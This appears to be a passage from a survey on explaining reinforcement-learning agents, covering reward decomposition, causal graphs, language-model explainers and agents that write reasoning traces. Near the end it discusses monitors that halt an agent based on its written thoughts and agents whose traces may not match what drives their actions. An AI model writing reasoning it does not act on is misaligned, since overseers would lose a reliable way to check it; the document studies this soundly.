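$$r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s',a^+), \qquad a^+ = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_{c'} Q_{c'}(s',a')$$

where a⁺ is the next action with the highest total. An earlier method, HRA, lets each part assume the next action that is best for that part alone. The frog's progress value would then assume that it keeps running forward, while its collision value would assume that it dodges every car. No single policy does both.

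Juozapaitis and colleagues compared the methods in a small grid world with cliffs, gold and treasure. The HRA agent reached the square directly below the treasure and then walked into a wall until the game ended. Its separate values showed that it avoided the treasure because taking it would end the game, whereas after any other move the agent expected it could still collect both the gold and the treasure. The agent trained with a shared next action found the best route, and its values came close to the exact ones. The researchers proved that these values become correct when a table stores them, but for neural networks their evidence is experimental.

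Juozapaitis and colleagues call explanations from HRA misleading because its values don't match the rewards the agent will receive. The explanations do mislead a user who wants to know what will happen next. But the HRA agent chose its move by adding up those values, so "I expected to collect the gold" was the real reason for the move, even though the forecast was false. A developer needs that reason to find the fault.

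The separate values revealed other problems in Lunar Lander, a game in which the agent lands a spacecraft. Designers often add shaping rewards, which are small rewards for intermediate progress that make learning easier. Near the landing pad, avoiding a crash should have mattered most in the agent's choice of actions, but the shaping rewards for speed and distance determined its actions almost entirely. The HRA agent also had large positive values for reward types that could only be negative, an error the researchers traced to the algorithm that adjusted the network's weights.

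A developer has to split the reward into components before training, and an agent that has learned only the total needs retraining. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, extends the method from Q-learning to actor-critic agents, in which a policy picks the actions and a separate part estimates values. The reasons given are less closely tied to the actions in these agents, because the values guided the policy's training but don't select the action directly.

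Separate values can also help people who aren't developers. In the study by Anderson and colleagues, bars showing such values improved participants' descriptions of an agent.

### Tracing an action through a causal graph

Explanations based on reward types show what the agent stands to gain, but leave out the steps leading to it. Explanations by expected states are more common than those by expected rewards, with 16 works against 10 in Saulières's survey. Madumal, Miller and colleagues explain actions with a chain of states in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*.

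An action influence graph has a node for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable affects another. Each arrow is labeled with the action that produces the effect. For the frog, moving right could increase the free space ahead, and moving up through that space could increase the number of rows crossed, which leads to a completed crossing.

To answer "why?", the system follows the arrows from the action to the rewards. It keeps only the action's immediate effect and the variables just before the reward. It might answer, "I moved right to have free space ahead, because the goal is to reach the far side."

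To answer "why not?", the system compares two chains. In an example from the strategy game *StarCraft II*, a user asks why the agent built a supply depot and not a barracks. The system simulates the conditions under which building a barracks would be the right choice, which include having three supply depots. The agent has one, so the system answers that the agent needs more depots to destroy more enemy units and buildings. The template method for "why didn't you?" also reports a difference, but it compares logged states without tracing what an action leads to.

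The developer draws the arrows by hand. During the agent's training, a regression model, which fits a formula to data, estimates how strongly each action changes each variable. The researchers tested these formulas by using them to predict the agent's next action, and the best version was right 94.7% of the time in *StarCraft II*. In the five other tasks, the best accuracy ranged from 57% to 86%. It was lowest for a walking robot whose actions vary continuously, which the method can't represent well.

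Madumal and colleagues also tested the explanations on 120 online workers, divided evenly into four groups. Participants watched five clips of the agent playing and could ask "why?" or "why not?" about its actions. They then saw eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. A correct answer earned two points and "I don't know" earned one.

| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
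| Causal | 10.90 |
| Causal, with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| One relevant variable | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The causal group scored significantly higher than the group with no explanation (p = 0.006) and the group that read about one relevant variable (p = 0.034). The detailed version had no significant advantage over either group. Answering "I don't know" every time would have earned a score of 8, so people without explanations had learned very little from watching. Participants also rated the causal explanations as more complete and satisfying than those about one variable, but trust in the agent did not differ significantly.

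The relevant-variable group read sentences based on one of Khan and colleagues' templates, without the minimal sufficient sets, so the study doesn't compare the two full methods. Because both groups saw a graph with the text, the improvement can't be credited to the text alone.

Better predictions don't show that the chain was the agent's reason for acting. The method doesn't support the claim in a follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), that the graphs capture causal relationships in the agent's knowledge about the world. The developer supplies the arrows, the regression describes how the game responds, and the explanation doesn't use the agent's Q-values. The method would give the same explanation for the two frogs because moving right has the same effects for both, whether or not those effects are why each frog moved.

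### Predicting the influence of each reward

In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022) leave the agent unchanged and train extra models alongside it. Each model, called an influence predictor, learns how strongly one source of reward affects each part of the environment. The frog might have one predictor for cars and another for the far side of the road.

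The predictors learn from the same moves as the agent, but each receives only its own reward, with any minus sign removed:

$$U_c(s_t,a_t) = |r^c_{t+1}| + \gamma \max_{a'} U_c(s_{t+1},a')$$

Removing the sign means that the car predictor gives high values near cars and low values far from them. When a user asks why the frog didn't go up, the system answers in four steps:

1. Simulate the path the agent will take after moving right.
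2. Simulate the path it would take if it first went up.
3. Average each predictor's values along both paths.
4. Write a sentence for each predictor whose averages differ noticeably.

Suppose the car predictor averages 0.1 on the path to the right and 0.6 on the path up, while the other predictor's averages are nearly equal on the two paths. The system then mentions only the cars: "If I go up, I will pass through places influenced by dangerous cars; going right feels safer." The developer supplies the names and the template. Words such as "feels" and "fear", which appear in the researchers' examples, make the text sound natural but don't correspond to anything in the predictors.

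Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested the explanations with 81 people in a simple grid game. The agent had to reach a green square, and participants predicted whether it would go up or down around some coloured shapes. They didn't know which shape was dangerous. The researchers arranged the first round so that every guess was wrong, showed an explanation, and scored the next two rounds.

| Explanation | Second round correct | Third round correct | Both correct |
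|---|---|---|---|
| Experiential | 90% | 95% | 86% |
| Heatmap of values | 79% | 79% | 63% |
| Average Q-value of each path | 81% | 81% | 67% |
| None | 75% | 70% | 55% |

The experiential explanations were significantly better than no explanation, but not significantly better than the heatmap or the Q-values. The gap between 86% and 67% is four people in groups of 21. The experiential text also named the dangerous shape, for example "the dangerous blue obstacles", which was the fact participants needed. Participants who saw the heatmap or the Q-values had to infer it. The result supports naming the source of a reward, which a sentence from reward decomposition could also do.

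The predictors may not match the agent's reasons, since the agent would make the same moves without them. Like HRA, each predictor also assumes that the next action will be the one that maximises its own reward, so the car predictor estimates how strongly cars would affect a frog that headed straight for them. A path beside a car can therefore score highly even if the agent would never step in front of the car.

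The predictors in the grid game also discounted future outcomes much more heavily than the agent did, using a discount factor of 0.5 rather than 0.99. A danger five steps away kept 95% of its weight for the agent but only 3% for the predictors. If the agent had chosen its route because of a distant danger, the text might well have left that danger out.

Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested how well the predictors matched the agent's behavior by combining them to guess its actions. The guesses were right 72% of the time, or 76% when a trained classifier combined the predictors. Agreement rose to 83% in states where at least one predictor gave a value above 0.1. A correct guess doesn't prove that the predictors identify the agent's reason for acting.

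### What the developer has to build

The methods differ in cost and in how closely their numbers are connected to the choice of action:

| Method | What it requires | Source of the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal sufficient explanation | a complete model of the task | the planner's own calculation |
| Reward decomposition | named reward types and a value for each, from the start of training | values that choose the action |
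| Action influence graph | a graph drawn by hand and formulas fitted during training | a model of the environment |
| Experiential explanation | an extra predictor for each reward source and a way to simulate paths | separate predictions |

Reward decomposition has the most direct connection to an agent's choice of action when the agent acts on its Q-values. If the frog overestimates the danger of going up, "to avoid a collision" is still its reason for not going up, even if the road was safe. But if the error comes from a separate predictor, the developer would be attributing the predictor's mistake to an agent that never used the prediction.

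*TalkToAgent*, a recent system, splits an agent's reward into parts after training, so the agent needs no retraining. A language model reads the code that calculates the reward, identifies the parts and rewrites the code to report each one separately. A simulator then runs the agent forward and records when each part of the reward arrives, and the language model describes the results. The developer still needs the reward code and a simulator.

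The answers from *TalkToAgent* describe what the simulator predicts, which may differ from what the agent learned to expect. For the HRA agent below the treasure, a simulation would show that the agent hits the wall and collects nothing, but not that it stays there because it expects gold.

*TalkToAgent* also accepts broader contrastive questions. Its test task is to keep the water in a set of connected tanks at chosen levels by adjusting the voltage of two pumps. A user can ask what would happen if the agent held a different voltage for several minutes, behaved more cautiously, or followed a simple on-off rule. For "more cautiously", the system makes the voltage follow the agent's choices more slowly and simulates the result. The system matched users' questions to the right tool 96.7% of the time, but this figure doesn't measure whether the explanations were faithful.

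*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) removes the need to draw a causal graph by hand. Its test case is a strategy game in which each player controls many units. Experts choose the variables, such as the number of enemy barracks, and a statistical model estimates how much each variable affects each of the others when the rest stay the same. The system draws an arrow between two variables if the 95% interval for the effect excludes zero. This assumes that the chosen variables include everything that could affect both members of a pair. If something is missing, an arrow may connect two variables that change together although neither affects the other.

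Zhang and colleagues criticise action influence graphs for showing the obvious in such games. An arrow from attacking units to the enemy base is uninformative because attacking is what those units do. Their own graphs could show strategy instead. For instance, an arrow from enemy archers to the agent's heavy units would suggest that the agent builds heavy units in response to archers. Their system presents graphs, so a developer who wants sentences has to add templates.

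*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* explains why an agent didn't take the action a user expected by showing a picture of a state in which it would have. The agent has a world model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. The researchers train a second network on the same experience in reverse, so that it generates the state that should have come before the expected action. For example, if the agent is moving a frog across a road and the user expected it to go up, the picture might show an empty lane ahead. A template could turn this into the sentence "I would have gone up if no car had been in front of me."

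In the study, participants watched an agent fail to make coffee in a game world and had to identify which object someone had tampered with, and how. The pictures significantly improved their understanding compared with no explanation. However, a generated state may differ from the real one in several ways, only some of which may matter to the agent.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have so far applied counterfactual explanations of agents only in simplified environments such as grid worlds and Atari games. In those environments, a developer can easily remove a car and rerun the policy. For a robot on a real road, the developer would first need a simulator accurate enough to show what the robot would do without the car.

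## Having a language model explain a trained policy

A developer can tell a general language model, such as GPT-4, what situation an agent was in and what move it made, then ask why the agent made that move. For the road scene, the developer might write that a car is in front of the frog, another car is to its left, the space to its right is free, and the frog moved right. The model will probably answer that the frog moved to avoid the car in front.

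That answer is a guess, because the prompt contains nothing about the policy except one action. A frog that responds to traffic and a frog that always moves right from this spot get the same sentence, as they would from a generator trained on human explanations. For the text to depend on the policy, the developer has to put information about the policy into the prompt or train the language model on the policy's decisions.

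### How often the guess is wrong

*Understanding Your Agent* measured this in a search-and-rescue task on a grid of 20 rooms. An engineer clears rubble, which may hide victims, and a medic rescues the victims. The agents had three kinds of behaviour. "Rescue" agents deal with rubble and victims as soon as they find them, "search" agents explore every room first, and "fixed" agents walk a set route and ignore everything else.

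For the first two kinds, the researchers picked states in which both would make the same move for different reasons, much like the two frogs. GPT-4 explained the moves, and an expert checked whether each explanation identified the agent's behaviour:

| Information in the prompt | Rescue | Search | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| State and action | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| State, action and a sample of the agent's other moves | 60% | 0% | 5% |
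| Action and a path through a decision tree | 90% | 90% | 80% |

The rescue and search figures come from 20 explanations each, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 0% and 90% is clear. Without the path, GPT-4 tended to describe every agent as a rescuer, which was correct only for the actual rescuers.

The samples of other moves hardly helped in this test, though they were reasonable to try. *Mental Modeling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models* (2024) points out that language models can learn from input-output pairs in their prompts, which might let them work out a policy from its history.

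### Copying the policy into a decision tree

The method behind the last row has four steps:

1. Train a decision tree to imitate the policy.
2. For the state in question, follow the tree from its root to a leaf and record the result of each test on the way.
3. Turn this path into text and put it in a prompt with the action.
4. Ask the language model for an explanation.

The developer does step 1 once per agent and the other steps for every explanation. The tree is a surrogate policy, a simpler model that people can read in the agent's place. Training looks for the tree with the lowest average error:

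$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{s,a \sim \pi^*}\left[\mathcal{L}(s,a,\pi)\right]$$

Here π* is the agent's policy, Π is the set of allowed trees, and the loss 𝓛 is high when a tree does not predict the agent's action a in state s.

The simplest way to train the tree is to record the agent and fit the tree to the recordings. But if the tree then controls the frog and makes one mistake, the frog can end up somewhere the agent never went. The tree has no examples for such places, so it is likely to make more mistakes. An algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", adds the missing examples. It lets the tree control the frog, records the states the frog reaches, looks up what the agent's policy would do in each one, adds these states and actions to the training data and fits the tree again. It repeats this several times.

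The extra states can also help with explanation. If the tree brings the second frog to its usual spot when no cars are near, the policy still moves right. This new example is evidence against a tree that tests for cars.

The follow-up paper *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* develops the same method and describes it as using only observed states and actions. However, DAgger requires someone to run the policy on the states that the tree reached, so recordings alone are not enough.

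### The path and the prompt for the frog

For the frog that responds to traffic, the tree might test whether a car is in front and then whether the right is free. The path for the road scene would then be "a car is in front, the right is free". This path has no test for the car on the left, so that car doesn't appear in the prompt.

For the second frog, the tree might first test whether the frog is in column 4 of the first lane. The path would then be that one condition, and the language model would receive a different prompt for the same move.

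A full prompt has four parts. For the first frog, they might look like this:

| Part | Invented content |
|---|---|
| The environment | A frog crosses a road on a grid. It can go up, go right or stay. A collision ends the game. |
| What the path means | These features of the state are directly related to the agent's choice. The agent may not be acting optimally. |
| Worked examples | Three paths and actions, each with an explanation by a human expert |
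| The case to explain | A car is in front. The right is free. The frog moves right. |

Only the last part changes between explanations, and a program fills it in. The researchers used the first part to correct likely errors. For instance, GPT-4 tended to reverse north and south on their grid, and language models tended to treat rubble as impassable, which it isn't in this task.

The model might reply, "The frog moved right because a car blocked the way forward and the space to the right was free." It may add "to avoid being hit", but the path doesn't state the agent's purpose, so that phrase comes from the model's general knowledge. The researchers want the model to make such inferences. A search agent's path mostly tests whether rooms are unexplored, so exploration is a reasonable guess at the agent's purpose. The details are less reliable. When search agents were heading for a distant room,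 the explanations identified their behaviour 90% of the time but the correct destination only 25%.

Real paths are also much longer than the frog's. One worked example in the prompts lists 32 test results, most of them about rooms that contain no rubble or no engineer. The expert's explanation gives one result, rubble in a nearby room, as the reason, although the path also lists rubble in another room. The tree doesn't rank its tests by importance, so whoever writes the explanation has to choose which results to mention.

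### Where the sentence can depart from the policy

The first place for an error is between the policy and the tree. The follow-up reports how often the trees chose the agent's action:

| Task | Agreement with the agent |
|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 83% to 100% |
| *Pacman* | 78% |
| BabyAI (walk to a red ball among other objects) | 75% |

The system writes an explanation only if the tree and the agent choose the same action. This rule prevents some false explanations, but it leaves about a quarter of the moves in BabyAI unexplained, and these may include the odd ones users most want explained. A tree can also match the agent's action for the wrong reason, like the *Pong* surrogate that tracks only the ball.

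Because the agents in these experiments followed hand-written rules, the researchers knew the correct reason for each move. Decision trees are well suited to copying such rules, so the results don't show how well the method works on a trained neural network.

A second error can arise when the language model turns the prompt into an explanation, because language models sometimes present invented information as fact. *Understanding Your Agent* counted such inventions by hand in seven types of situation and found them in 0% to 15% of explanations based on a path and 12% to 60% of those based on the state and action alone. Adding sample moves sometimes raised the rate. For fixed agents, it was 57% with samples, 30% without them and 5% with a path. The paper suggests that GPT-4 was more cautious when it had no information about the agent's behaviour.

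The follow-up also had GPT-4o rank explanations from four language models against the known reasons. Path-based explanations usually came first, and changing the format of the prompts made little difference. In *Pacman* with GPT-4, however, GPT-4o ranked the explanation from the state alone as the most correct in 40% of cases and the path-based one in 32%. Pacman's rules were to eat food and avoid ghosts, as most would expect, so a guess may often have been right. All four language models date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones may invent less.

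### Readers do not catch the inventions

In *Understanding Your Agent*, 40 people compared pairs of explanations. They preferred path-based explanations to those based on sample moves and to a template that only listed the path. They did not prefer a human expert's explanations to the path-based ones.

In the follow-up, 29 people, mostly university students, predicted an agent's next move before and after reading an explanation. Their predictions were significantly better with path-based explanations than with no explanation, the template or explanations based on sample moves. The size of these gains is uncertain, because the paper's main text and appendix give the same figures for different comparisons. Predictions did not differ significantly between path-based explanations and the expert's, but this time people preferred the expert's. They had no significant preference for path-based explanations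 over those based on sample moves.

The template listed every test on the path and contained no fabricated claims, yet people predicted less accurately with it than with the language model's explanations. The language model seems to help by selecting and interpreting the tests, but this step also introduces fabricated claims.

Participants marked anything in the explanations that they thought was false, but their marks had no significant relation to what the model had actually made up. In interviews, some said they had noticed that an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but liked it as much or more, because it could have been valid for some other policy. Developers therefore can't rely on users to catch errors. A program could at least check the facts in each sentence against the state before users read the explanation.

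Another 10 people could ask the language model follow-up questions. They found this helpful for search agents but not for rescue agents. Like GPT-4, they had expected the agents to rescue, so the search agents' moves surprised them. The language model answered what-if questions without running the policy on the altered state, so its answers were guesses.

### Writing a policy summary from a log

Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), in *SySLLM*, use a language model to describe an agent's behaviour in general. Their system works as follows:

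1. Run the agent for 50 episodes.
2. Turn each observation and action into a caption, such as "move forward", and log it with the reward so far.
3. Put the whole log in a prompt with a description of the task and ask for a summary.
4. Generate ten summaries and keep one.

To choose among the ten summaries, the system converts each one into a list of numbers representing its meaning and averages the lists. Summaries close to the average tend to be general and those far from it tend to be specific, so the system keeps the fifth closest.

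The test agents moved through small grid worlds with keys, doors, lava and moving obstacles. Six of the seven were trained with reinforcement learning, and the seventh acted at random. One trained agent could see only a 3-by-3 area, and its summary described it as using a "right-wall method", moving forward until it met an obstacle and then turning. The random agent's summary described unstructured behaviour and repeated, unnecessary actions.

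The captions can also introduce errors, and they limit what a summary can mention, as predicates do for template answers. Admoni and colleagues wrote rules that produced captions directly from the grid and refined them by trial, but they don't report an error rate. To caption camera images, a developer would need an object detector or a vision model, which also makes mistakes.

Six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning watched two-minute videos of the trained agents and wrote their own summaries. The researchers split all the summaries into points and gave full credit for a match and half credit for a partial match. The system's summaries covered 81.4% of the experts' points, and the experts agreed with 81.9% of the system's points.

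Admoni and colleagues conclude that the language model invented very little, but its summaries missed nearly a fifth of the possible credit. Some of that shortfall may reflect behaviour that was in the log but not in the short videos. Every expert rejected the claim that an agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles". Checking would happen inside the network, so neither the log nor a video could show it. Other claims are easy to verify. For example, one summary gave an average of 15 to 25 steps per episode, and the true average was 20.25.

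In a user study, 192 people watched two minutes of an agent's play, then compared the text summaries with videos from HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a method that selects short clips of important and varied moments. They rated the text higher on every question, and 75.5% preferred it.

Each participant then received only text or only video summaries and had to pick the matching agent from three short videos. They did this once for each of three agents, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the text and video groups for any of them. For the agent with the 3-by-3 view, however, people who read the text were significantly more confident (p = 0.0008).

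Some comments show that readers can mistake a description of an agent's behavior for its cause. One participant believed that the text revealed "many strategies and code that the agent is using", such as always turning right at a wall. The agent was a neural network, and the language model had inferred this rule from the agent's moves.

### Training the explainer to make the decision recoverable

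*Translate Policy to Language* rewards its language model when a reader could work out the agent's decision from the model's text. The prompt does not include the decision. If it did, the model could earn the reward without giving any reason.

To score an explanation, a second language model, called the proxy, reads the situation and the explanation and gives each possible action a probability. Each sentence earns the change it makes to the probability of the agent's actual action:

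$$r_k = p(a \mid c, y_1,\dots,y_k) - p(a \mid c, y_1,\dots,y_{k-1})$$

Here a is the agent's action, c is the situation, and y₁ to yₖ are the first k sentences. Suppose the proxy gives "right" a probability of 0.4 at the start, 0.6 after "A car is in front of the frog" and 0.9 after "The space to the right is free". The two sentences receive rewards of 0.2 and 0.3. A sentence about the colour of the frog would receive no reward. The whole explanation receives a further reward if it leads to the correct action.

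Proxies make mistakes, so the researchers don't use their scores directly. They train another network, the flow model, on the scores of three proxies, using only explanations from which a proxy picked the correct action. It learns by flow matching, a technique for turning random numbers into realistic outputs:

$$\min_{\varphi} \; \mathbb{E}\left\| (z_1 - z_0) - \varphi(t, z_t) \right\|^2, \qquad z_t = t z_1 + (1-t) z_0$$

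The starting point z₀ is random noise, z₁ is a proxy's scores for the possible actions, and zₜ is a point on the straight line between them, with t running from 0 to 1. The network φ also takes the situation and the explanation as input, and learns the direction from the noise to the scores. Starting from different noise gives a range of plausible scores, just as readers might judge the same explanation differently. The average score for the agent's actual action replaces the proxy's score in the reward.

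The paper includes a proof that this brings the rewards close to human judgements if the proxies' errors are random noise of a known type. The proof sets the distance between the proxies' scores and human scores to zero, but a later lemma gives that distance a positive value, so the evidence for the method comes from its experiments.

One experiment used agents that had learned to fight battles in *StarCraft II*. The explainer received four consecutive steps with the last action missing, and GPT-4o tried to recover that action from the explanation:

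| How the explainer learned | Actions recovered |
|---|---|
| Flow-model rewards | 76.4% |
| ReFT, the best alternative | 72.2% |
| Proxy scores used directly | 64.0% |
| Imitating example explanations | 58.2% |
| No training for this task (o3-mini) | 45.5% |

The explainer can still name the action it predicts, as in one explanation that describes moving east as the best choice. When the researchers hid such statements from GPT-4o, recovery fell only from 76.4% to 74.3%, so most of the information was in the reasoning. They also tested the method on 45 people, but with mathematics problems instead of agents. The participants recovered the correct answer 89.2% of the time, compared with 63.5% for ReFT.

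### A recoverable decision can have another cause

An explanation can be unfaithful even if a reader can recover the agent's decision from it. For example, "A car is in front and the right is free, so the best move is right" lets a reader recover the move of both frogs, but it gives the wrong cause for the second frog's move. Similarly, in the search-and-rescue task, GPT-4 predicted the fixed agents' next action correctly 65% of the time when its prompt included sample moves, but it never identified the reason for the action.

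*Translate Policy to Language* claims faithfulness only from a functional and behavioural perspective, meaning that the text reproduces what the policy does. Its training examples support this narrower reading because another language model, o1-mini, wrote them after receiving the situation and the correct decision. They are guesses, like GPT-4's answers about the frog. Further training then favours whichever reasons lead to the right action, whether or not the policy used them.

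Recoverability is more useful for finding bad explanations. In about a quarter of the *StarCraft II* cases, GPT-4o could not recover the agent's action, and some of those explanations may have justified an action the agent didn't take. The developer knows the actual action and can discard those explanations. Training on varied situations, such as the second frog's usual spot with no cars around, also discourages the explainer from citing the car.

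### Letting the language model call tools

A language model can also rely on other programs for the analysis. *TalkToAgent*, for example, runs simulations to answer contrastive questions and has a tool that shows which inputs mattered to an action.

This moves the possible errors elsewhere, since the language model may pick the wrong tool, set up the wrong simulation or misdescribe a correct result. Showing the tool's output beside the text lets users check the description. Users also have to specify the alternative themselves. The researchers propose extending the system to questions that name only a desired outcome, such as maximising one part of the reward, and having it find suitable actions itself.

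### What each approach costs

These methods all need some preparation, though not a collection of human explanations for the agent. For the tree method, a developer has to run the policy many times, describe the task, write templates for the tests and get roughly three example explanations from an expert. The state must consist of named features, because the tree can't work with raw images. Each explanation then takes one call to a language model. The summary method needs captions and ten generated summaries per agent, and a tool-calling system needs working tools and a simulator.

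The trained explainer takes the most work to set up. It needed example explanations from o1-mini, and training took 14 to 30 hours on four high-end graphics cards, depending on the task. It also learns to explain only one policy, so if the developer retrains the frog, the explainer may need retraining too. With the tree method, the developer only has to refit the tree.

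## Agents that produce reasons while choosing

A developer can design an agent to produce a textual justification while it chooses an action, instead of attaching an explainer that leaves a finished policy unchanged. This removes the need for a surrogate policy or a separate explainer, but the agent may still choose its action without relying on the justification.

### Pointing to facts in a knowledge graph

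Peng, Riedl and Ammanabrolu (2021), in *Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language*, built an agent of this kind for text adventure games such as *Zork*, in which the player reads descriptions of places and types commands like "take egg". Their agent, HEX-RL, does the following at each step:

1. A language model reads the game's text and answers fixed questions, such as "What am I carrying?"
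2. The agent stores each answer as a fact with a subject, a relation and an object, such as ⟨egg, is, interactable⟩. Together, the facts form a knowledge graph that grows as the agent explores.
3. The agent sorts the facts into four smaller graphs: attributes of objects, things the player has, things in the room, and other information such as how places connect.
4. An attention mechanism gives weights to the contents of the four graphs, and the policy uses the weighted result to choose an action.
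5. A program takes the facts with the largest weights and puts them into templates, such as "I have {object}".

For the frog, the two facts with the largest weights might become "Car is in front of frog" and "Right is free". The reader has to work out how these facts led to the move. In one step from *Zork*, the agent is up a tree and takes a jewelled egg, and its explanation is "egg is interactable". That is a condition for taking the egg, but it doesn't explain why the agent chose to take it.

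The attention weights are part of the agent's own calculation, which ties these sentences to the action more closely than a rationale. The policy works from the vector

$$v = q + \sum_{i=1}^{4} \alpha_i \odot g_i$$

where gᵢ represents one of the four smaller graphs and αᵢ holds its attention weights. The term q represents the game's text and the whole knowledge graph. Because q reaches the policy whatever the weights are, a fact with a tiny weight can still influence the action. Peng and colleagues describe the selected facts as those that most influenced the choice, but their evaluation covers game scores and human ratings. It doesn't include deleting a fact to see whether the agent acts differently.

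HEX-RL adds purposes to its explanations only after it has finished playing, so these longer explanations are post-hoc. A program searches hundreds of saved games for steps that depend on each other. If the agent always took the egg before opening it, "open egg" becomes a reason for "take egg". The program also uses a language model trained on human games to keep only the candidates whose commands a human player would be likely to type. Because of this filter, the explanations partly reflect how people play.

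The design did little harm to performance. Over nine games, HEX-RL finished training with an average of 28.2% of the available points, compared with 30.8% for the best rival and 22.6% for an agent without a knowledge graph. Its best scores during training averaged 35.8%, slightly above the best rival's 34.9%.

Forty people compared HEX-RL's sentences with fragments of the game's text that another attention mechanism had picked out. They significantly preferred HEX-RL's sentences for confidence, human-likeness and understandability, although some found them robotic. The fragments were often incoherent, which made them a weak baseline. In a second study, people understood the agent's actions in light of its goal significantly better with explanations covering a whole game than with step-by-step ones.

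### Writing a thought before each action

HEX-RL can express only the types of fact its questions cover. Other agents write a reasoning trace, which is free text that the agent produces before its action and feeds into the choice of that action. If s is the state, z the trace and a the action, the probability of a trace and an action together is

$$\pi(a, z \mid s) = \pi(z \mid s)\,\pi(a \mid s, z)$$

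The agent first writes a trace based on the state, then picks an action based on both the state and the trace. Suppose the frog writes "A car is in front, so I should move right" with probability 0.8 and, having written that, moves right with probability 0.95. The probability that it writes this trace and then moves right is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76.

Hu and Clune (2023), in *Thought Cloning*, trained such an agent to imitate demonstrations in which every action comes with a thought. The agent moves through a grid of rooms, sees only the 7 by 7 squares in front of it, and carries out missions such as fetching a box from behind a locked door. One part of its network writes the thought and another picks the action. Training minimises

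$$L = -\sum_t \Big[ \alpha \log \pi(z_t \mid m, o_{1:t}, z_{1:t-1}) + \log \pi(a_t \mid m, o_{1:t}, z_t) \Big]$$

Here m is the mission and o₁:ₜ are the observations so far. α, which Hu and Clune set to 2, controls how much the thoughts count. The first term is the usual penalty for assigning low probability to the demonstrator's words, and the second is the same penalty for the demonstrator's action.

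The thoughts came from a program that solves the missions with hand-written rules. Hu and Clune translated its internal plans into phrases such as "open red door to explore". These plans produced the program's moves, whereas the *Frogger* players may have invented some of their reasons.

The trained agent learned faster and succeeded more often than an agent that imitated the same moves without thoughts, and its lead was larger on missions unlike those in training. Before picking something up or taking any other action besides moving around, it almost always named the action in its thoughts. Hu and Clune therefore used a monitor to halt the agent whenever it named an action they had declared unsafe, such as touching a red object. This prevented nearly all such actions.

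Halting works as long as the thought predicts the action, even if the thought doesn't cause it. Another test showed that changing the agent's thoughts changed what it did, so its actions depended on them at least in part. When the researchers replaced the agent's thoughts with those of the solving program, the agent succeeded almost every time, even on the hardest missions.

The agent's thoughts also helped with debugging. An early version did well in training but failed in tests, where its thoughts kept switching between wrong plans. Hu and Clune realised that they had always given it perfect thoughts in training, so it had never practised recovering from a bad one. They fixed this by gradually making it rely on its own thoughts.

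Hu and Clune hope to train later agents on videos of people thinking aloud. They warn that such agents could pick up human flaws, including the habit of giving false but persuasive rationalizations.

### Robots that describe the scene and plan a movement

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes a camera image and an instruction and outputs movements for a robot or vehicle. Developers usually start from a model that already handles images and text, then train it on recordings of robots. Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained one to write a trace before each movement of a robot arm. The trace always has the same parts:

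| Part of the trace | Example, partly invented |
|---|---|
| Task | Put the carrot in the red bowl. |
| Plan | Move to the carrot, grasp it, move to the bowl, release it. |
| Current subtask | The robot has grasped the carrot, so move to the bowl. |
| Movement | The bowl is to the right, so move right. |
| Gripper | The gripper's position in the image, in pixels |
| Objects | The name of each object and a box around it, in pixels |

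The last two parts make the model locate things in the image. They help the robot act, but most readers would skip them.

Writing traces by hand for millions of movements would be impractical, so Zawalski and colleagues generated them with software. One program described each scene, another found the objects, and a third worked out the direction of movement from the robot's next four recorded steps. A language model received the instruction, the scene description and the movements, then wrote a plan and a short reason for each step. Its reasons were therefore guesses about actions already recorded, like those language models produce for a finished policy. The robot is trained on these guesses and learns to write similar ones before it acts.

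Training with traces improved the arm's performance. With the usual camera position, the arm succeeded in 66% of trials, compared with 44% for the same model trained without traces. From an unfamiliar camera position, the rates were 64% and 30%. A version that wrote only about subtasks reached 48% in both settings, so writing about positions and movements also helped.

Zawalski and colleagues also used the traces to diagnose failures. In one trial, the arm was supposed to pick up a screwdriver but reached for a hammer, which the model had labelled as a screwdriver in its trace. This false label may still be the real reason for the movement, just as a wrong forecast can be the real reason for an agent's choice. Zawalski and colleagues caution that the model could write one plan and follow another, although they found that traces and actions often matched closely.

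In another test, a person could interrupt a trial once to correct the robot with advice such as "release the mushroom now!", and a language model rewrote the robot's trace to follow that advice. On tasks where the robot had succeeded only 32% of the time, the reported increase in the success rate was 48%. Models without traces received similar advice through their instructions and benefited less, which suggests that the traces influenced the robot's movements.

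### When the action goes around the trace

The state s appears twice in the factorisation, once in the choice of the trace and once in the choice of the action. The agent can therefore choose its action from the state alone and ignore what it has written. Two frogs might write the same trace in the road scene and move right equally often. A developer can tell them apart by replacing the trace and leaving the scene unchanged. The table gives invented probabilities of moving right:

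| Trace fed to the frog | Frog that uses its trace | Frog that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| "A car is in front, so I should move right." | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| "The way ahead is clear, so I should go up." | 0.05 | 0.94 |

Training for reward alone doesn't favour the first frog, because both collect the same reward as long as they write their own traces. The developer could hide the state from the part that picks the action, but the trace would then have to contain all the information needed to choose the action. That might be possible for a frog with three moves, but a robot arm needs precise positions, which are hard to put into a sentence.

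A trace can correctly state the cause of an action even if the agent ignores the trace when choosing. For example, if the frog moves right because its network detects the car directly, then "a car is in front" states the true cause, even though the trace did not affect the move. A trace that the agent ignores needs the same checks as any other justification.

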